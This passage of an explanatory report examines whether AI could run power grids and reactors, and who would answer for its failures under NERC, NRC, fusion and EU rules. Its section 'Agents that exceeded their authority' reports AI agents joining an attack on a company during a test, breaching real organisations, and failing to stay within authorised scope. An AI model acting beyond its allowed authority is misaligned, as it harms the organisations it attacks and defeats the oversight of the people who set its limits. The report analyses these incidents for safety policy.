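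Fault is still disputed. Aagesen also blamed planning mistakes by Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, and improper disconnections by utilities, according to Argus Media's *TSO error, generation loss led to blackout* (2025). Red Eléctrica (2025) replied that it had assumed in its planning that generators would meet their obligations, and that some had failed to absorb the required reactive power. After the final report, the company said it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The inquiry did not assign liability.

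Restoration would be the hardest part to leave to a machine trained on past data, because Spain had never restarted its whole grid after a collapse like this one. Several attempts to restart local sections from scratch failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and crews had to supply those areas from neighbouring ones. Voice communications also failed at some companies. Even so, Portugal had its grid back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain by about 4 a.m. The human operators had hours to recognise a failed attempt and try something else.

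### Agents that exceeded their authority

An empty control room would also require the AI system to stay within the authority that people had set for it. Several reports from 2026 describe AI systems that did not. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal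 safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). None of these systems controlled energy equipment. The risk is small for a neural network that can only set magnet voltages. It is larger for an LLM agent in a control room, which can write programs and use many tools and so has far more ways to exceed its instructions. A supervisor who approves the agent's proposals can't catch an action it never proposed, so its limits would have to be built into equipment that it can't change.

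## Who is accountable when AI controls energy infrastructure

An operating limit can keep an AI agent from opening a circuit breaker, but somebody has to choose that limit and answer for the damage if the limit is wrong. When a control-room operator makes a serious mistake, an employer can retrain or dismiss them, and an investigator can ask what they were thinking. These responses make little sense for a neural network. Its makers may not have foreseen what it did, and the person on shift may have had no real chance to stop it.

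### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In outline, he argued:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets both conditions. If it fails in normal use, the maker is responsible. If the user ignores the instructions, the user is.
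3. A machine that learns can develop behaviour that its maker did not write and its user cannot predict.
4. So it may be unjust to blame either of them when the machine causes harm.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

The third step is weaker for some controllers than for others. The network that controlled TCV's magnets stopped learning before it reached the real machine, so its makers could test the finished version. A company that puts such a network in charge of a power line can foresee that it will make mistakes, even if it can't foresee each one. Many legal systems apply similar reasoning to the owner of a dangerous animal, who must pay for an attack even if nobody could have predicted it.

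Deciding who pays for damage settles only part of the question of accountability. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: blame for harm, the ability to explain a decision to the people it affects, the ability of public bodies to account for their decisions, and the duty to prevent harm. After a blackout, a utility could compensate every customer and still be unable to explain why its controller disconnected one district instead of another.

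### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person nearest to an accident often gets the blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame even though an indicator light had misled them.

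Control-room operators who approve an AI system's proposals could be blamed for decisions they had no time to check. Suppose an agent proposes 60 switching actions an hour and each takes five minutes to check properly, so the operator can check only 12. If the operator approves all 60, the log will show 60 human decisions, although the agent effectively made 48 of them. An investigator who read only the log could blame the operator for any of the 60.

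### Holding the organisation liable

A practical reply to Matthias is that the law can assign liability without finding a guilty mind. The licensed organisation chose the tool, earns money from it and can pay for the damage, so it should stay liable whatever tool it uses. Nuclear law already works much like this. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, which cover many countries, a nuclear plant's operator must pay for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong, usually up to a limit.

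The reply is less convincing for grids, because grid organisations often don't pay for most of the harm a blackout causes. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the grid operator ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits, including those over the 2021 emergency.

Limited liability also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If a precaution costs $c$ a year and lowers the annual probability of a blackout by $\Delta p$, it pays for itself when

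$$\Delta p \, L > c$$

where $L$ is the loss that the decision-maker would bear. Suppose a better test programme for a controller costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance of a $5 billion blackout from 2% to 1%. It saves the public an average of $50 million a year. If the company would have to pay only $50 million after a blackout, the programme saves it $500,000 a year, so on financial grounds alone the company wouldn't buy it. Regulators therefore also set rules about staffing, equipment and testing, and fine companies that break them before any accident happens.

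### North American grids

NERC's reliability standards require trained people in the control room but place the main duty to act on the organisation. *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires grid operators to staff every real-time position that controls the main grid with someone who holds a NERC certificate. The certificate covers subjects such as voltage, emergencies, and balancing supply and demand. Failing to staff a position with a certificate holder counts as a severe violation because the standard has no lower severity level.

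A footnote allows uncertified "personnel" to do this work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the task. The drafters had human trainees in mind. Replying to comments on a draft, NERC (2010) said its drafting team believed that nobody should leave a trainee in control of the grid.

This footnote may not apply to an AI agent, which isn't obviously "personnel". If it did, the certified operator would keep ultimate responsibility for an agent that, unlike a trainee, might act too fast to supervise.

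NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires the organisation to act to keep the grid reliable, "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* gives nearly the same choice to reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across wider areas. NERC also gave notice that it would retire an older standard, *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority*, when it revised its transmission operations rules.

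The distinction between an organisation's own actions and its instructions to others could matter a great deal for AI. The standard doesn't require a person to approve each of the organisation's own actions. NERC accepts the settings of automatic switching equipment as evidence that an organisation has carried out its plan to bring the grid back within limits. A learned controller could therefore probably switch the organisation's own equipment without a person approving each action, if a certified operator was on duty.

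NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. Power plants and local utilities must obey one unless they physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. If an AI system, rather than a person, ordered a utility to disconnect customers, the utility might have no duty under this standard to comply. Routine automatic signals already reach power plants without individual approval, so this uncertainty matters most in emergencies, when there is little time to resolve it.

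The standard gives certified operators one useful power over automation by requiring their employer to let them approve planned outages and maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. If a learned controller counts as such equipment, an operator could refuse to let engineers take it offline for an update during a heatwave. The employer must also ensure that a person or an automated system assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. The employer is responsible for violations, and fines can exceed $1 million a day.

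NERC has said little about how much authority AI should have. In its April 2024 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, it told the US Department of Energy that AI might help control voltage and frequency, and might adapt the settings of protection equipment so that people no longer have to. NERC called its view preliminary and said its research included some AI-generated information.

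Adaptive protection, in which a program changes relay settings as grid conditions change, would delegate a lot of control because relays act too fast for anyone to catch a wrong setting in use. People also choose bad settings, as the Iberian blackout showed, but an engineer can check a fixed setting before an emergency. With adaptive protection, the engineer would have to check the program that chooses the settings.

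NERC also suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. That would ease a shortage of skilled staff but leave the less experienced operators accountable for decisions they were less able to judge.

### American fission plants

The rules for existing US reactors focus on the person at the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids a plant's licence holder to let anyone but a licensed operator manipulate the controls, with exceptions such as training. Federal regulations define controls as apparatus whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor".

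Reactors already have automatic controllers and shutdown systems, so the rule doesn't forbid all automatic action. But K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the existing rules don't allow load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. If an AI system running a grid requested less power from a conventional nuclear plant, a licensed operator would have to make the change.

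A newer set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Companies can choose it for new reactors instead of the older rules. As eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* sets out, only licensed people may manipulate the controls, but load following is legal if at least one of the following can immediately refuse an unsafe demand:

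- an automatic protection system with stricter thresholds than the reactor's usual ones
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Under this provision, an automated control system can refuse a demand from the grid without an operator's approval. Suppose an AI system on the grid instructs a reactor to cut its output by 200 MW in a minute, but the plant can safely cut only 15 MW in that time. The plant's control system could reject the instruction. The provision doesn't require that system to follow fixed rules, so a learned controller could in principle do the job if the company convinced the NRC that it was safe.

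Part 53 also creates a class of plants that need no human action to handle the accidents in their safety analysis. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, these plants can use "generally licensed" operators, who don't need individual licences from the NRC. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the licence automatically covers anyone whose job may involve the controls and who follows the conditions. The NRC can suspend an operator for breaking rules or endangering the plant. Operators must also stay sober on duty and report a felony conviction within 30 days. A company could give an AI controller as much authority as the plant's licence allowed, but this system of personal accountability would still need a person who could be penalised.

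The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further in its proposed rules for very small reactors, called Part 57, which it published in May 2026 as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. The rules divide plants into two classes. An operator-dependent plant needs human action to keep radiation doses within a set limit, so its operators would need individual licences. An operator-independent plant can stay within the limit by itself and could use generally licensed operators. In either case, the company would propose a staffing level and justify it with an analysis of what people at the plant need to do. Once the NRC approved the plan, it would become part of the plant's licence.

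The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in its summary that Part 57 would let companies include features for "off site or autonomous operation". Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Sharing operators across reactors would largely solve the cost problem described earlier. The two operators on duty would add about $51 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if they oversaw one 5 MW reactor, but about $2.50 if they oversaw 20.

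It could also leave those people overstretched when several reactors need them. If each of $N$ reactors needs attention for a fraction $q$ of the time, and the problems are unrelated, the chance that at least two need it at the same moment is

$$1 - (1-q)^N - Nq(1-q)^{N-1}$$

If 20 reactors each need attention 2% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 6% of the time. A shared software fault or a storm could make all 20 need attention together. Reactors that meet the NRC's test for an operator-independent plant would protect the public from radiation in that case, but a hospital connected to one of them could still lose power.

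Part 57 would keep some role for people. Operators would need a way to shut the reactor down immediately, and only licensed people could use the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't expect operators at operator-independent plants to have a role in safety functions, but it would let them approve a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". Part 53 also reserves this power for people. An AI system could therefore run a plant within its licence, but it couldn't decide by itself to depart from the licence in an emergency.

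These proposals could still change. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.

A separate proposal from July 2026 would revise the rules for large reactors as well. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, it would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". That standard is easier to apply to a pump with decades of failure records than to a learned controller with none. A company might call a strange command unrealistic because the controller had never issued it, even though the controller had never met the conditions that would cause it.

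The NRC was also preparing a new AI strategy in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* describes plans that mainly concern the agency's own work, such as helping inspectors spend less time on administration. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said that for AI at the plants it regulates, the NRC needs to understand what a system does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. The published plans don't yet set a standard of evidence for a controller that acts without approval.

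### Fusion plants

Fusion companies face fewer rules about who may control their machines. In 2023, the NRC decided to regulate fusion under its framework for radioactive materials, which also covers particle accelerators. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024. Many states do the licensing themselves under agreements with the NRC, including Massachusetts, the site of SPARC, and Virginia, where CFS plans to build ARC.

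Britain made a similar choice. The Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that a fission plant needs. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive regulate fusion plants in England instead.

Fusion has lighter rules mainly because it involves no chain reaction. If a controller fails, the plasma cools and the reactions stop. The remaining dangers include radioactive tritium fuel, dust and structures that neutrons have made radioactive, and the energy stored in the magnets. A company has to show that it can protect workers and the public from these, but it doesn't need licensed reactor operators. A learned controller could run the plasma without a person approving its commands, as several already have in experiments.

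This largely leaves the company to decide how to test control software. A disruption that wrecks the inside of a tokamak but releases no radiation may be mostly the owners' problem. If it could also damage the barriers that contain tritium, the company would have to include it in its safety case, and the regulator would have to consider the controller's reliability. A disruption would also cut off ARC's entire expected output of about 400 MW at once, so the grid operator would need reserves ready whether or not AI had caused the problem.

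British law gives companies a strong reason to keep evidence about their AI controllers. Employers must reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. In a criminal case, the employer has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. A company that couldn't explain why it had trusted a neural network would struggle to prove that, even if nobody could show exactly why the network had failed.

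### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Companies that make or use high-risk systems have extra duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

The meaning of "safety component" could decide whether these duties apply to a controller that runs part of a grid. The Act defines safety components to include those whose failure would endanger people or property, which seems to cover such a controller. But an explanatory passage at the start of the Act describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. An AI system that monitors a grid for dangerous overloads fits that description, but one that balances supply and demand may not, because the grid can't function without that balancing.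 If regulators followed this narrower description, the AI system with more control could face fewer duties.

Conventional automation falls outside the Act if people alone wrote its rules. For example, the Act wouldn't cover a motorised switch that connects a shunt reactor when the voltage passes a fixed threshold, but it might cover a learned controller for the same switch.

Article 14 sets out what human oversight means for a high-risk system. The maker must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

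- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to trust automatic output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 lets an AI grid controller act without a person approving each action, as long as somebody can supervise it and step in. The company that uses the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is a good rule against moral crumple zones because it makes the company responsible for giving supervisors real power. However, some actions are over too quickly for anyone to override, and warning supervisors not to trust the system too much doesn't ensure that they check it.

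Makers and users that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as electricity supply from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law making this change took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

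A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software including AI, applies to products sold from December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries or damage to their private property without proving that the maker was careless. Businesses can't use it, so a factory that lost a week's production in a blackout would need another legal basis. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

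### Advice on AI in control systems

The most direct advice against letting AI act alone comes from nine security agencies in seven countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that run physical equipment, including power plants and grids. It mainly concerns learned systems and AI agents, although companies can also apply it to older automation. Among other things, it advises owners to:

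- consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- decide in advance how bad the AI's results must be before that happens
- send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network

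CISA and its partners consider large language models particularly unsuitable for safety decisions because these models can produce plausible but false information. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. They say that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They don't specify which humans, but they tell companies to define everyone's role beforehand to avoid confusion over liability after an accident.

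One recommendation is that companies log the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. This could help protect operators from unfair blame, because an investigator could see whether an operator had chosen an action, approved it, or only been logged in when the AI took it. The log would be more useful if it also recorded how long the operator had to decide and what information was on the screen.

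The guidance is voluntary, but after an accident a court or regulator might ask why a company had rejected its own government's advice. CISA also acknowledges that most international technical standards for AI suit office computer systems better than industrial equipment. A company may therefore have no detailed standard to test its controller against.

States can check how utilities actually use AI through audits such as New York's. The most useful evidence would be which commands each system can send without approval, who can stop it, and how often they have.

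The rules differ in how far they would let AI act alone and in whom they hold responsible. Where they don't mention AI, the answers in this table are interpretations of their wording.

| Rules | Could AI act without approval of each command? | Who would answer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Probably, on the grid operator's own equipment | The grid organisation; certified operators for the tasks they supervise | In force |
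| Rules for existing US reactors | Not to follow changes in demand | The licensed company and its licensed operators | In force |
| Part 53 | Yes, to follow changes in demand, if something can refuse unsafe requests | The licensed company and its operators | In force |
| Part 57 | Yes, within a design and staffing plan that the NRC has approved | The licensed company and its operators | Proposed |
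| US and UK fusion rules | Yes, if the company can control the hazards | The company | In force |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if people can supervise and stop it | The system's maker and the company that uses it | Duties apply from December 2027 |
| Joint security guidance | Only to a limited extent | People, without specifying which | Voluntary |

### Licence applications written by AI

AI can also affect safety before a plant exists, by helping to write the documents that persuade a regulator to approve it. The US Department of Energy promotes the 208-page draft that AI produced in a day as a way to speed up licensing without lowering safety standards. FedScoop reports that Microsoft, Everstar, two national laboratories and the NRC took part. Taking part could help the NRC learn where such drafts go wrong, but it also means the agency helped demonstrate a method whose results it may later have to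 judge.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that writing a safety case is part of making a plant safe, not just paperwork. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a plant will be safe enough. Engineers who have to explain in writing why a backup pump will work might discover that the pump and its sensor share a power supply. If a language model writes a fluent explanation instead, nobody may do the thinking that would have exposed the problem.

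The objection applies more strongly to an AI system that writes the original safety analysis than to one that converts an existing analysis into another document, because writing the original involves far more of the work that finds faults. The government's test started from an existing analysis, so engineers had presumably already done much of the thinking. Copying a pump's specifications from one document to another teaches an engineer little. But a conversion can still introduce errors, for example by leaving out the conditions under which a claim is true.

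Expert review would catch some of these errors. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, told a symposium that the agency's experts always check what AI produces, according to FedScoop. But reviewers can still miss errors in a long document. If one page in 100 contained a serious mistake, a 208-page application would have about two on average. Reviewers who caught 90% of them would still leave at least one mistake in about 19% of applications. Human authors make mistakes too, so AI drafting should be compared with human drafting by the errors that remain after review.

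Legal responsibility is clearer when AI drafts a license application than when it works in a control room. NRC rules require the information in an application to be complete and accurate in all material respects, and the applicant can't transfer that duty to a software supplier. The engineers who sign the documents could still become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance to catch, if managers gave them two days to check what used to take a team a month to write. Researchers could test the AI Now Institute's argument by planting known faults in a safety analysis and comparing how many engineers find while writing the application themselves with how many they find while checking an AI's draft.
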